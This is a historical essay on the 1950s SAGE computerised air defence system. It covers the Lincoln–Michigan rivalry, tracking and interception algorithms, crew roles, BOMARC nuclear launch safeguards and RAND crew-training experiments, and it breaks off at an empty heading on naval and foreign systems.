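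Volmar's closer reading of the proposal shows that ADIS combined analogue and digital parts, although Rozee calls it an analogue update of the existing defences. The designers left out a general-purpose digital computer because they thought it would be too costly and too risky to count on by 1955, but they expected such computers to take over later.

ADIS had technical risks too. Each track took up 82 binary digits, or bits, and the plan was to send 60 tracks a second, or 4,920 bits a second. Experiments on telephone circuits had reached only about 500 bits a second. Microwave links could carry the higher rate, but the equipment to send and receive digital data at that speed was still in the laboratory.

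Forrester attacked the timetable within weeks. He argued that equipment the Air Force wanted in wide use in 1955 had to exist as a complete working system in 1952, and Michigan had only an outline. He expected ADIS no earlier than 1958 but thought Lincoln would meet its own date of 1955. Volmar considers this reasonable engineering criticism, but Forrester was far too optimistic about Lincoln's schedule. Lincoln's system, SAGE, began operation in 1958, within the range of 1958 to 1960 that the Michigan group had guessed for a system like it. Forrester later recalled that Lincoln had asked for perhaps ten times as much money as Michigan and five times as much time.

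In January 1953 Valley and Forrester's team published a full counter-proposal, the Lincoln Transition System, which the Air Force later renamed SAGE. One centre would follow up to 600 tracks, and if weapons or tactics changed, programmers could rewrite the instructions without replacing any equipment. The team thought that five to twenty people could keep the programs up to date for the whole network, but the contractor needed several hundred programmers even after the main program was finished.

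### Cape Cod and the cancellation

Lincoln could also demonstrate a model, the Cape Cod System, in which radars on and around the cape sent data by telephone line to Whirlwind in Cambridge. Strategic Air Command bombers played the enemy, and Whirlwind calculated courses for real interceptors to meet them. By late 1953 the model had one long-range radar and two short-range ones and could follow at most 64 aircraft, about a tenth of the number Lincoln was promising for a single operational centre.

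Early in 1953 the Air Force sent a group of generals to compare the two projects. They watched live interceptions on screens at Lincoln, with the pilots' radio calls playing over loudspeakers, and saw pen plotters draw simulated ones at Willow Run. Valley was annoyed that most of the officers were equally impressed by both. The Michigan director, Harry Goode, had chosen simulation because it was a cheap way to find faults before anyone built the system. But a simulation contains only the difficulties its designers put into it, while Lincoln's real flights showed that actual radars, telephone lines and aircraft could work together, at least on a small scale.

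The visits did not settle the matter. In January Killian had written to the Secretary of the Air Force that MIT was ready to withdraw if the Air Force kept supporting a competitor. IBM, which was building Lincoln's computer, offered Michigan only limited help. Michigan's backers in the Air Force also struggled to find a manufacturer for ADIS. Western Electric, the best-suited firm, returned the specifications without comment, and the one promising bid, from General Electric, came late.

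On 6 May 1953 Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, who commanded Air Force research, cancelled ADIS. He told Chidlaw that the Air Force was backing Lincoln "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". Valley liked to credit the decision to a conference in England, where he had shouted at Goode to sit down and Goode had obeyed. Killian's threat is a more likely cause, since the Air Force could not easily replace MIT. Test results are unlikely to have been the reason, because the full Cape Cod model did not run until the autumn and the Bell Laboratories review of Lincoln's design, which was not entirely favourable, came in December.

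### The threat, or a machine in search of a use?

The simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union built a nuclear bomb, the old defences could not cope, and the Air Force bought a machine that could. Much of the timing fits. The Valley committee met within months of the first Soviet nuclear test. McMullen credits news of the Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 with ending the Eisenhower administration's resistance to automated air defence. The National Security Council approved it on 6 October, as part of a package it expected to cost $20 billion over five years.

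Volmar offers a different account, based on the "garbage-can" model that the organisation theorists Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In their model, problems, solutions, decision-makers and occasions for a decision arise separately within a large organisation. A solution becomes attached to a problem largely because both are present at the same time, and people later tell the story as if the problem had led to the solution. On this view, Whirlwind was a solution without a problem until 1950, when it became attached to the unsolved problem of air defence. Similarly, Norman Kristy, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, reported in 1963 that people who worked with SAGE commonly said it "was designed backward".

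The paperwork supports Volmar. Under Air Force rules, the future users should have stated their needs, and headquarters should then have approved a formal requirement, before anyone bought equipment. Headquarters approved the requirement for this system in February 1955, nearly two years after it had chosen the computer, and the users had asked for ADIS instead. The Air Force picked Lincoln's design in May 1953, three months before the thermonuclear test, so the test cannot explain the choice of machine, though it may have persuaded the government to pay for automation.

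Valley's part in the story fits the garbage-can model less well. By Volmar's own account, Valley's committee had the idea of a central machine to analyse radar data before Valley had heard of Whirlwind. He started with the problem of low-flying bombers, worked out what kind of machine he needed and then looked for one, whereas the model gives reason to doubt that decisions happen in that order. Only his meeting with Forrester was luck. Michigan's engineers, who were working on the same problem and had no Whirlwind to save, also proposed automating track handling and expected digital computers to follow. The Air Force would therefore probably have built some kind of computerised air defence without Whirlwind, though perhaps several years later and with control spread over more centres.

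The cancellation of ADIS is harder for Volmar to explain. March and Olsen contrast their model with the ordinary view that people want different things and get them in proportion to their power. Killian wanted a secure contract, and IBM wanted to learn how to build digital computers. Both had something the Air Force could not do without, and both got what they wanted. That looks much more like the ordinary view than like a chance meeting of problem and solution.

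## How did SAGE turn radar echoes into steering orders?

SAGE divided the defended area into sectors, each with a direction center where a computer tracked aircraft over the sector and calculated how fighters and missiles could reach the hostile ones. Everett, Zraket and Benington, who had helped build the system, described its design in *Sage* in 1957, when the Air Force planned about thirty centers and none was yet in service. The first opened in New Jersey in July 1958, and by 1963 the network covered 23 sectors, one of them in Canada, according to *The SAGE Air Defense System*, a 1986 memoir by Jacobs, one of the computer's designers.

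### From the radar to the drum

The Boston sector ran from Maine to Connecticut and reached hundreds of miles out over the Atlantic. Suppose a jet bomber had entered it from the east at 600 mph. A picket ship or patrol aircraft might have detected it first and reported it by teletype or voice, and staff at the center would have entered its position and estimated speed by hand. The program then moved the track forward at that speed for up to six minutes without another report, according to *Automatic Tracking System Transfer Function* (Bleier and Vassalotti, 1957), an internal Lincoln Laboratory memorandum. The bomber would have flown 60 miles in that time.

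Closer in, equipment at each radar site automatically turned echoes into digital messages giving their direction and distance, and sent them down a telephone line at 1,300 pulses a second. That was more than twice the rate experiments had reached when Michigan's engineers proposed ADIS in 1952. A center's sources could together send it more than 10,000 bits a second, enough to fill about eight such lines.

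The messages arrived at irregular times, and the computer could not stop its other work for each one. A row of circuits collected the pulses of each message as they came in. When the message was complete, it moved to a second row, which left the first free for the next message. The equipment then wrote the message into the first empty slot on a magnetic drum, a spinning cylinder that stored data on its surface. The drum had separate heads for the telephone equipment and the computer, so neither had to wait for the other.

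The equipment also marked each message with its time of arrival, because several seconds might pass before the computer read it, and an aircraft flying at 600 mph travels a mile in six seconds.

### A large program in a small memory

Each direction center had two IBM AN/FSQ-7 computers, which filled a whole floor and contained almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. One ran the air defence while the other stood by, underwent maintenance or helped test other equipment. Several times a minute, the active machine sent the standby any changes in the air picture through a shared drum, so the standby could take over in a few seconds without rebuilding every track from new radar reports.

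Each SAGE computer's main memory held 8,192 words of 32 bits each, stored in small magnetic rings called cores. The air defence program was about 75,000 instructions long, and each instruction took one word, so the memory could hold at most a ninth of the program at once, even with no data in it. IBM later enlarged the memory to more than 65,000 words.

The rest of the program stayed on drums. A short control program in the core memory fetched a block of instructions and the data it needed, ran the instructions, and returned the updated data to the drum before starting the next block. The computer went on calculating while words moved between drum and memory, pausing for six millionths of a second for each word. Everett and colleagues considered this very valuable because input and output took up well over half of the running time.

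The tracking programs ran in a 15-second cycle called a frame, divided into three five-second subframes. In every subframe, the computer read the operators' keyboards, put new radar reports on the map, matched them with tracks, predicted where each aircraft would be next, and prepared the displays. In the first subframe it also counted the tracks, and in the third it also checked for aircraft that had turned or that it was tracking poorly. Once a minute it updated a five-minute history of each track.

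If the computer finished its work early, it waited for the clock before starting again. The designers preferred this to running the program as fast as possible because a fixed schedule made inputs and outputs easier to coordinate.

The computer carried out about 75,000 instructions a second, or about 1.1 million in a frame. Lincoln had promised that one center would follow up to 600 tracks. With 600 tracks, the computer could have carried out fewer than 1,900 instructions per track in each frame for all its work, including displays and weapons guidance.

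Separate equipment redrew the operators' screens every 2.5 seconds from a table on another drum, so the computer had to rewrite only the entries that had changed. Each redraw could include 20,000 characters, 18,000 points and 5,000 lines across all the consoles.

### Putting every radar on one map

A radar measures distance and direction from its own site. To compare reports from different radars, the computer had to convert them all to positions on a common map. If a radar stood 50 miles east and 20 miles north of the map's origin and reported an aircraft 80 miles away on a bearing of 60 degrees, the calculation was:

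east = 50 + 80 × sin 60° = 119.3 miles

north = 20 + 80 × cos 60° = 60 miles

The AN/FSQ-7 stored the two coordinates of a position in the two halves of one word and processed both with a single instruction. This roughly doubled its speed in position calculations.

The program then made two corrections. It adjusted for the slanting distance that radar measures up to the aircraft, which is longer than the distance over the ground. An aircraft at 40,000 feet with a slant range of 20 nautical miles is above a point 18.9 nautical miles away. The program also allowed 2.5 seconds for the delay between detection and the arrival of the data at the center, during which a 600 mph bomber flew about 0.4 miles. Bleier and Vassalotti give an eighth of a mile as the largest error the program would leave uncorrected in either case.

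The map also depended on accurate information about the radars. If one radar's bearings were off by one degree, an aircraft 100 miles away would appear 1.7 miles from its true position, and a second radar could show it somewhere else. One contributor to *Stories about SAGE*, a collection of recollections by people who worked with the system, remembered that one aircraft could produce multiple returns because the computer did not have the radar sites' exact locations. Another, Robert Martina, who ran tests for the contractor Western Electric, recalled trips to find the fixed objects that caused permanent echoes on radar. Engineers used these objects to correct the radars' bearings.

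### Matching reports to tracks

To detect a new aircraft, the program looked for two reports close enough together to have come from the same object. It then opened a tentative track, which became established if later reports fitted it.

This could go wrong even in a simple test. *Air Defense Biweekly* (1953), a Lincoln progress report, describes a flight on 23 January 1953 meant to show the computer finding a fighter automatically. The program had problems, and the aircraft sent up to observe the trial flew high enough that the computer started tracking it instead.

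By 1957 the center's staff could switch off automatic detection in areas with heavy traffic or many ground echoes by covering those areas with overlays or semi-opaque paint on a device called the Area Discriminator. Operators started the tracks there by hand.

Once a track existed, the program predicted its position for each subframe and looked for reports near that point. It divided the map into boxes and compared each report only with tracks in the boxes around it. Comparing every report with every track would have been too slow, because 400 reports and 600 tracks make 240,000 pairs and the computer could carry out only 375,000 instructions in five seconds.

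SAGE searched for radar reports within two circles around each aircraft's predicted position. A one-mile radius was enough for an aircraft flying straight. The outer circle had a radius of five miles to allow for a turn and for a frame with no report.

The program also dropped any tentative track within two miles of an established one. This removed duplicates, but it would also have removed the track of a second bomber flying close to the first. The memorandum allows for this by defining a track as representing "one or more aircraft", so there could be fewer tracks than bombers.

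### Smoothing the track

A report seldom fell exactly on the predicted position. The aircraft might have changed speed, or the radar might have measured its position slightly wrong, and one report could not show which. The program therefore moved the track part of the way towards the report. The general rule uses two weights, *a* for position and *b* for speed:

new position = predicted position + *a* × (reported position − predicted position)

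new speed = old speed + *b* × (reported position − predicted position) ÷ time between reports

A weight of 0 ignores the report. If *a* is 1, the track jumps all the way to the reported position.

For example, suppose the program predicts an aircraft at 100.0 miles along its course, flying at 600 mph, and the radar reports it at 100.6 miles. Let *a* be 0.5, *b* be 0.2 and the time between reports be 12 seconds. The difference is 0.6 miles, so the new position is 100.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 100.3 miles. The speed rises by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 miles per 12 seconds, or 36 mph, to 636 mph. For the next report, the program predicts a position of 100.3 + 2.12 = 102.42 miles.

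SAGE used this kind of rule with smaller weights. For an aircraft flying straight, Bleier and Vassalotti give weights of 5/16 for position and 1/16 for speed, with speed measured in miles per 15-second frame. The program applied both weights to the average difference for all reports that fell in the inner circle during a five-second subframe. The same difference of 0.6 miles would move the position to about 100.2 miles and raise the speed by only 9 mph.

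If the 0.6 miles came from radar error, the lighter weights did much less harm, but if the aircraft really was flying at a different speed, they made the program slow to correct its speed estimate. With a report every five seconds, a track whose speed was 60 mph too high would still be almost 30 mph too high a minute later. Gunners' predictors had involved the same trade-off during the war.

SAGE's programmers dealt with turns separately. If a whole frame passed with reports only in the outer circle, and those reports lay close together, the program treated the aircraft as having turned. It then used heavier weights for sideways movement (9/16 for position and 1/4 for speed) and kept the lighter ones for movement along the old course. According to the memorandum, this was because an aircraft is more likely to have turned than to have changed speed.

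The program waited for a full frame so that a few bad reports would not bend the track, but this made it slow to follow a turn. Under these rules, a 600 mph jet in a steady 1 g turn would stay in the inner circle for about 20 seconds. The program could apply the heavier weights 15 seconds later at the earliest, and by then the jet would have turned more than 70 degrees.

When the program had difficulty following an aircraft, it alerted an operator. After 13 frames of poor tracking (a little over three minutes), it marked the track as lost, stopped matching reports to it, and moved it at its last known speed until someone intervened.

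Later engineers found a more systematic way to choose the weights. In *Tracking Study*, a British naval report, Quigley (1972) showed that the least-squares form of such tracking equations is a special case of the Kalman filter. The Kalman filter recalculates the weights as radar reports arrive, based on how uncertain the track and the new measurement are.

### Comparing tracks with flight plans

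The computer next checked whether the track was friendly. Military and commercial pilots had to file flight plans, which reached the center by teletype. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central* (1959), a manual for newcomers to the equipment, explains that the computer continuously matched these plans with radar returns. It notified staff each time an aircraft left its planned course and kept a count of these departures.

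An aircraft could also identify itself as friendly by IFF. Pilots crossing the coast had to use set corridors, give code words and fly prearranged manoeuvres. The program could class a flight as friendly if it had started in a designated area. This saved work on local traffic, but it would have misclassified a low-flying bomber that the radars first detected there.

The bomber in this example would have had no flight plan and given no IFF reply, so the program would have labelled it "pending", meaning awaiting identification. Officers would then have had to decide whether it was hostile.

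### What happened when the computer was full

The computer reserved a set of storage locations, called a channel, for each track. When a fighter took off and no channel was free, the program cleared one by dropping another track. According to the memorandum's glossary, it dropped friendly tracks first, then tentative ones, then pending ones, and finally "fakers", which were aircraft playing the enemy in exercises. Up to four fighters could wait for a channel, and an alarm alerted staff when the program had marked a track for removal to make room.

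Giving fighters priority made sense because the computer could steer only the fighters it was tracking. But a tentative track might be a bomber that radar had just picked up, and a pending one might be a bomber that nobody had yet identified. In a heavy raid, both groups would have grown just as more fighters took off. The program kept tracks that officers had already labelled hostile or unknown, so the risk of losing a bomber's track was greatest when identification fell behind.

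The computer could also run out of processing time. The contributor to *Stories about SAGE* who remembered the multiple returns also recalled that a full run of the program took longer as data built up. When a run reached 15 seconds, "we would start dumping data". Crews tried to prevent this by admitting only the data they needed for their current task.

Everett and colleagues, however, wrote that the program performed its operations at the same frequency regardless of load. The two accounts are consistent if the veteran meant the time the work took within each 15-second frame. On a quiet night, the computer would finish early and wait for the next frame. As traffic increased, the wait would shrink to zero, after which the crew or the program had to discard something.

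### Calculating where to meet the bomber

Once officers had assigned a fighter to the bomber, the computer calculated a heading that would bring the two together. Computers had been able to do this for some years. Jacobs dates the first live demonstration of an automatic interception, using the Whirlwind computer, to April 1951.

Suppose the bomber is 60 miles due north of the fighter and flying east at 600 mph, and the fighter flies at 800 mph. To meet the bomber, the fighter must move east at 600 mph too, while its northward motion closes the 60-mile gap.

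If the fighter's heading is θ degrees east of north, its eastward speed is 800 × sin θ. This must equal the bomber's 600 mph, so sin θ is 0.75 and θ is about 49 degrees. By Pythagoras, the fighter's northward speed is √(800² − 600²), or about 529 mph, so it covers the 60 miles north in about 6.8 minutes. In that time the bomber flies 68 miles east, and the fighter flies 91 miles to the same point.

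For a bomber flying in any other direction, the same reasoning leads to a quadratic equation for the meeting time. Some cases have no solution. If the fighter in this example could fly at only 600 mph, it would need all its speed to match the bomber's eastward speed, and it would fly parallel to the bomber without getting any closer. Tizard's equal-angle rule from 1936 gives the same parallel courses. That rule assumed both aircraft flew at the same speed, whereas a computer could use the actual speeds.

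Errors in the bomber's track led to errors in the calculated meeting point. If smoothing had put the bomber's speed 36 mph too high, as it did after a single bad report in the illustration above, the computer would have steered the fighter for a meeting after 7.4 minutes, at a point nearly 11 miles too far east. The computer also had to account for wind, because a fighter's heading and airspeed describe its movement relative to the air. An 80 mph wind would carry the fighter nine miles in 6.8 minutes, so the computer stored wind speeds for different places and heights.

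SAGE also recalculated the heading as new reports came in. Everett and colleagues wrote that weapons guidance needed only several seconds from input to response, so SAGE could correct an error in the first heading during the flight.

### Sending the orders

The computer could send the heading to the fighter by data link, a radio channel for digital messages, or a controller could read it to the pilot. *Stories about SAGE* reprints a 1998 newsgroup post about the data link by a retired fighter pilot who signed himself Walt BJ. When he flew test missions from Richards-Gebaur Air Force Base in Missouri, a dot in the cockpit showed him which way to steer.

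The first version of the link used frequency division, which sends several signals at once on different frequencies. Pilots nicknamed it "fiddle", and the Air Force gave it up as unreliable after several years. The replacement used time division, in which the signals take turns on one channel. He remembered it working so well that pilots and controllers almost stopped talking. The controller sent a standard test message at the start. The pilot then followed the dot, said "Judy" when taking over for the attack, and reported whether the interception had succeeded.

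SAGE also guided BOMARC, a long-range anti-aircraft missile. The ground computer directed its climb and cruise, and near the target the missile's own radar took over for the final dive. In August 1958, a SAGE computer at IBM's plant in Kingston, New York, guided a BOMARC launched from Cape Canaveral against a target drone.

SAGE guided missiles as well as fighters, which led to at least one odd result. After an interception, the computer could give a fighter directions back to its base. The retired pilot recalled that during an exercise somebody tried this command on a simulated BOMARC missile, which turned round and headed back to its base. The real missile could carry a nuclear warhead and had no way to land. He said the Air Force then disabled the command for BOMARC.

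### The missing turn

On one of his first test missions with SAGE, the same pilot spent most of the flight weaving to follow the steering dot. Afterward, he reviewed the mission with the controller and several programmers. They found that the program had made "no allowance" for the fighter's turning radius, so he had overshot every turn by as much as six to eight miles.

The computer treated the fighter as a point that could change direction instantly. A real aircraft flies a curve, so after a 90-degree turn it is one turning radius to the side of the line the computer had calculated. The radar then showed the fighter out of position, and the computer ordered a correction. The correction required another turn, so the fighter overshot again.

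The pilot wrote his account about forty years later, but the overshoot he gives, six to eight miles, is about right for a fast jet in a moderate turn. The radius of a level turn is the speed squared, divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and the tangent of the bank angle. At 600 mph, the radius is 4.6 miles with the wings banked at 45 degrees and 7.9 miles at 30 degrees.

The tracking rules of January 1957 used a similar shortcut. Until radar picked up a newly launched fighter, the program moved its track at the heading and speed the computer had ordered, ignoring any time the pilot needed to turn. *Air Defense Biweekly* gives a practical reason for relying on known information in this way. In the 1953 experiments, having the computer calculate the fighter's velocity from its known speed greatly reduced the number of messages between the computer and the aircraft.

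Lincoln's engineers knew that turns mattered. The *Group 61 Biweekly Report* (1952) records that they demonstrated a "Final-Turn Interception Program" to visitors on 1 December 1952, with excellent results. The program that the pilot tested may have allowed for only the last turn onto the target, or the programmers may have left the calculation out when they rewrote the software for the production computer, but his account does not show which.

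Everett and colleagues had argued that SAGE could tolerate temporary errors because most of its operations ran in a feedback loop, with new data correcting old results. This worked for a garbled radar report, since the next one was probably sound, but not for the steering error, because every correction used the same faulty assumption. The fix was to calculate where the turn would end and start the straight course from there. Because the new heading and the end of the turn depend on each other, a program has to repeat the calculation a few times, much as a gun director did with a shell's flight time. The pilot remembered that after a while the steering "got pretty good".

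## What was left for people to decide?

SAGE's officers decided whether an aircraft was hostile, whether to attack it and which weapon to send. The computer did most of the work before and after those decisions, which is why the system was called "semi-automatic". *Some Documents of Historical Interest*, from the System Development Corporation (SDC), includes a 1956 staff paper that explains the term. SDC trained SAGE's crews and maintained its programs. Machines took over many of the functions that people had performed in the manual system, but a direction center still needed more than a hundred officers and airmen for air defence work alone.

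The paper also states that SAGE required more personnel and more skill from each of them. *People under SAGE*, a web history from Cold War Radar, states instead that automation reduced staff and eliminated some trades. The two accounts may describe different places. SAGE moved plotting and fighter control out of the radar stations and concentrated them in the direction centers, while the stations kept technicians to maintain the equipment.

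### Following a track through the building

Most of the crew worked on the fourth floor, where each main function had its own room, with up to 50 people in the largest. Everett and colleagues describe consoles with a 19-inch screen that showed a map of all or part of the sector. Operators could choose which kinds of tracks, radar reports and boundaries to display, and could request a special view. The computer could also put an urgent display on the screen without a request from the operator. Some consoles had a second, four-inch screen for text, such as the weather at several airbases or the reason the computer had rejected the operator's last command.

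Operators gave commands by pressing buttons, and the program accepted only the commands its programmers had provided for. All the keyboards together could pass the computer a little over 4,000 bits per reading, or about 800 bits a second at one reading every five seconds. The computer could send the consoles more than 100,000 bits a second, over a hundred times as much.

The surveillance crew saw the most evidence. They could look at radar reports as well as tracks, start a track by hand, and help the program when it lost an aircraft. But they could not find a bomber whose echo the equipment at the radar site had discarded as too weak.

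The identification crew worked mainly on tracks the program could not clear, like the "pending" bomber off Boston. They could label such a track hostile and pass it on. They had much less reason to examine a track the program had classed as friendly, even if the label was wrong. Psychologists later used the term "automation bias" for the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it.

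*Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a public lecture on SAGE, included an Air Force film that follows a hostile track into the weapons room. An alarm sounds, and the senior director and senior weapons director judge the size of the threat. They assign the track to a weapons director, who decides to send fighters and gives control of the interception to an intercept director. On the intercept director's screen, symbols beside the fighters show their target, the quality of the tracking and the numbers of the two directors responsible. The computer then sends guidance straight to the aircraft while the intercept director supervises.

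The film was publicity, and its identification officers take half a sentence, with no sign of doubt, to establish that the tracks are hostile. It still shows how the Air Force divided responsibility. Four officers handle the track after identification, and one of them explicitly decides to attack.

The crew could also change how much the computer did. According to a history by the SAGE Programming Agency (1971), the Air Force unit that took over the software, operators could run each function automatically or semi-automatically and modify the automatic features with their switches. Two centers running the same program could therefore divide the work between crew and computer differently.

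Everett and colleagues wanted people chiefly for "tactical judgments such as aircraft identification or weapons deployment and commitment". Evidence from the control rooms suggests that officers had firm control over whether to commit a weapon, but much less over the air picture they based that decision on. They could reject a target the computer showed them more easily than they could notice one it had left out.

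### Who could release a nuclear weapon?

Some of the weapons under SAGE's direction were nuclear. In 1956 President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces in advance to use nuclear weapons in air defence, so that commanders would not have to seek his permission during a surprise attack. Officers in a direction center could then decide whether to fire.

According to Ray's *BOMARC and Nuclear Armament, 1951-1963*, an official Air Defense Command history, launching a BOMARC missile required a special switch that only the senior director and senior weapons director could reach. A mechanical guard covered the switch, and a seal held the guard shut. Under the first rules, an officer could break the seal only when forces were at maximum readiness. In 1961, because sector commanders wanted proof that their missiles would respond, the Defense Department also allowed crews to use the switch in tests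 if they first made the missile inert.

The first model, the BOMARC A, could launch within two minutes, and the BOMARC B within 30 seconds. People at both the direction center and the missile site had to act deliberately to launch an A. The warhead armed itself only in the last phase of the flight. Another device protected people on the ground by destroying the missile if it flew below a set height, usually between 7,000 and 10,000 feet.

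The Air Force had its first BOMARC squadron in service by September 1959 but withheld the warheads until April 1960. Its nuclear safety group had noticed that nothing would hold a missile in its shelter if the booster ignited by accident. At the sites, anyone approaching a warhead had to be with at least one other person, and both had to understand the task, in case one of them was a saboteur or mentally ill.

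In January 1962, a safety survey at Langley, Virginia, found that one person who knew the BOMARC B well could conceivably get round these precautions and launch the missile alone, from either the missile site or the direction center. One method was to add a false track, already labelled hostile, to certain computer tapes. The sealed switch protected against an officer who fired without authority, but the launch equipment responded to data, so someone who could forge the data might not need the switch.

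The Air Force responded by requiring two people at the vulnerable equipment and strictly controlling the tapes. By the end of 1962 the safety group had decided that these measures were not enough and that the launch circuit itself should require a deliberate manual act at both places. The solution, adopted in July 1963, was an unwired telephone plug that blocked the data socket at the missile site, with a red streamer at least ten inches long to show that it was in place. The duty officer pulled out the plug when the direction center gave the order. The Air Force accepted the delay, which must have added some seconds to a 30-second launch.

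All these rules depended on crews following them. Inspectors visited BOMARC squadrons 34 times between 1961 and 1963 and failed them five times. At Suffolk County, New York, six missile shelters had no working intrusion alarm, and at Langley uncertified staff had been attaching and removing warheads. Each squadron that failed passed a second inspection, most within about six weeks. After refusing nuclear warheads for years, Canada agreed in 1963 to accept them for its two BOMARC sites on condition that the warheads stayed under American control.

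Fighters carried nuclear weapons too, including the Genie, an unguided air-to-air rocket that entered service in 1957. A direction center could send and steer the fighter, but the pilot fired the rocket. The F-106 interceptor had only one seat, so after takeoff no second person was on board to stop the pilot from firing a Genie. The two-person rule therefore protected the warheads best on the ground, where there was the most time.

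### Crews in a simulated war

Before SAGE existed, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, began studying how air defence crews behaved under load. The psychologist John Kennedy proposed the work in 1950. The resulting Systems Research Laboratory opened in Santa Monica, California, with the psychologists Kennedy, William Biel and Robert Chapman and the mathematician Allen Newell.

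They built a full copy of the manual direction center at Tacoma, Washington, and partial copies of three radar stations that reported to it. IBM machines calculated the movements of imaginary aircraft and printed them out for display on mock radar screens. The crew also received flight plans and early warnings, as a real crew would. SDC's paper records four series of experiments:

| Experiment | Dates | Crew | Purpose |
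|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | February to June 1952 | 28 college students | To study how an organisation behaves |
| Cowboy | January and February 1953 | Military | To repeat the work with a service crew |
| Cobra | February 1954 | Military | To train RAND's enlarged staff |
| Cogwheel | June 1954 | Officers of one air division | To teach the training method |

In Casey, the researchers trained the crew only as a preliminary to observing it. But the students performed so well after the training that Air Defense Command became interested in the training itself and supplied officers and airmen for Cowboy. The Cowboy crew worked eight hours a day for about five weeks while the researchers periodically made the raids harder. By the end it was coping with problems that SDC judged it could not have handled without the training.

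SDC is a weak source on this point, since it existed because of the training programme. Its paper also mentions no second crew that faced the same raids without special training, so ordinary practice may explain much of the improvement. However, students and servicemen both succeeded, which suggests that the result did not depend on military experience.

*The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, a 1959 paper by the four researchers, argues more broadly that a complex system can perform as its owners want only if they design and manage it to be flexible, and that this flexibility comes from the crew's ability to learn. On this view, designers should not settle every procedure in advance, because the crew will find better ways to use the equipment. SAGE put many procedures into a program that only programmers could rewrite, which left crews less room to improve them.

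In 1953 a joint group from RAND and Air Defense Command turned the experiments into a plan, the System Training Program. It required a realistic simulation, training for whole teams, and immediate results for everyone who took part. The Air Force paid RAND $1.2 million to develop the programme and try it in the air division that covered southern California.

To make an exercise, staff chose flights from a library of routes and gave each one a starting time. An IBM 701 computer calculated where each flight's echoes would appear at each radar station during a two-hour problem, and controlled a camera that recorded the echoes on film. Equipment at the stations read the film and displayed the echoes on the crews' own radar screens. Other staff telephoned in scripted reports, and a team at each site monitored the exercise.

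The Air Force first field-tested the film equipment in August 1954 and found it unsuitable without changes. It approved the equipment after a second test a year later. By May 1956 seven air divisions had the programme, and each received two new problems a month. SDC's paper gives no figures for how much the trained crews improved, although several generals who watched the exercises thought them valuable.

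In 1955 Air Defense Command asked RAND to train SAGE's crews as well, and to adapt and maintain the computer programs at each center. RAND's managers and trustees thought the work would conflict with the institute's main purpose, but they accepted because no other contractor was available. The group grew from fewer than six people in the autumn of 1951 to at least 800 five years later. In 1957 it became the independent System Development Corporation. Volmar reports that SAGE once brought the company $40 million a year, but that by 1971 its air defence income had fallen to $5 million.

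### Recording what operators did

A well-trained crew can still respond at the wrong moment for the computer. Harold Sackman, a researcher at SDC, had an unusual amount of evidence about this. *Chronicles as a Regenerative Recording, System Testing, and Analysis Concept for SAGE* (Sackman, 1963) describes a program that saved every input to the computer during an exercise, including each button an operator pressed. Replaying the tape through the computer reproduced the exercise almost exactly. Recording took at most 2 per cent of the computer's time.

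Earlier programs had saved only selected data, so investigators had to know in advance what they would need. With a complete recording, they could decide afterwards what to examine. Tapes from field tests at nine direction centers held about 50,000 console actions, and a single simulated battle involved more than 6,000, or about 60 for each member of a crew of a hundred. Sackman's colleagues also replayed a test from the Duluth sector to collect every alarm the computer had raised over an operator's mistake.

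How the computer handled button presses was especially critical, and Sackman planned to replay the same battle with three different methods to see which put a response on the screen soonest. The tapes preserved everything the operators entered, but a replay could not recover the conversation or reasoning behind it, which limited what the tapes could show about human decisions.

In 1964 Sackman took part in a test of how people and equipment worked together at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona. *Actors, Visions and Developments in the History of Computer Communications* (Hellige, 1993), the source usually cited for the result, reports that poor synchronization between human and machine operations frequently cut off the tracking of aircraft.

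Under the tracking rules of 1957, a delay of a few seconds could matter. Suppose an operator corrects the position of a 600 mph jet using a display that is 2.5 seconds old, and the computer reads the correction five seconds later. The jet has flown 1.25 miles in the meantime. For an aircraft on a straight course, the program searched within one mile of the predicted position, so unless it allowed for the delay, an accurate correction could make it miss the next radar report. Tracking could therefore fail even with a competent operator and a correct program. This is a calculated example, and the faults at Luke may have had other causes.

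### Dividing the work in theory

The best-known guide to dividing work between people and machines came from a 1951 report on air traffic control, which the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited. Its authors listed what each did better:

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
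| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time, and recalling what is relevant | Calculating and reasoning deductively |
| Reasoning from particular cases to general rules | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

SAGE's division of work largely followed the list. The computer did the repetitive calculations for hundreds of tracks, and officers made the judgements. But such a list goes out of date as machines improve. Everett and colleagues claimed only that people recognised certain patterns better than "any of our present computers", and they already saw the computer's ability to store a complete picture of the sector as one of its main advantages.

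The list also compares people and machines one task at a time and omits how work passes between them, which was the subject of Sackman's result. An engineer could give every task in the tracking room to whichever side did it better and still lose track of aircraft because people and machines were poorly coordinated.

Experiments did not always show that a system needed human operators. At the University of Illinois, Sinaiko and Shpiner (1960) tested a simulated air defence system called Cornfield, which performed well both when fully automatic and when people intervened to some extent. However, a simulation is a poor test of human judgement unless its designers include cases that require it, such as an airliner that has strayed off its flight plan.

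In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that within a few years human brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly" and would think as no brain had done alone. Computers of the time could solve a problem once somebody had formulated it. Licklider wanted them to help formulate problems too, and to let people control complex situations without depending rigidly on programs written beforehand. SAGE operators had no such freedom, because they could only give commands that a programmer had foreseen.

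Licklider had worked on the human side of air defence at Lincoln Laboratory in the early 1950s, and according to a footnote in the paper, the Air Force's research office funded most of the background work. Yet he did not regard existing military systems as examples of symbiosis. The paper describes "semi-automatic" systems as failed attempts at full automation, in which people mainly do the jobs that engineers could not give to the machine.

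That is a fair description of the surveillance room, where operators took over tracks the program could not follow, but not of the BOMARC switch. The computer already calculated the missile's course and sent its guidance signals, and adding an automatic launch command would have been easy. The Air Force installed a sealed switch because it wanted an officer to decide whether to launch.

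## How did navies and other countries automate their air defences?

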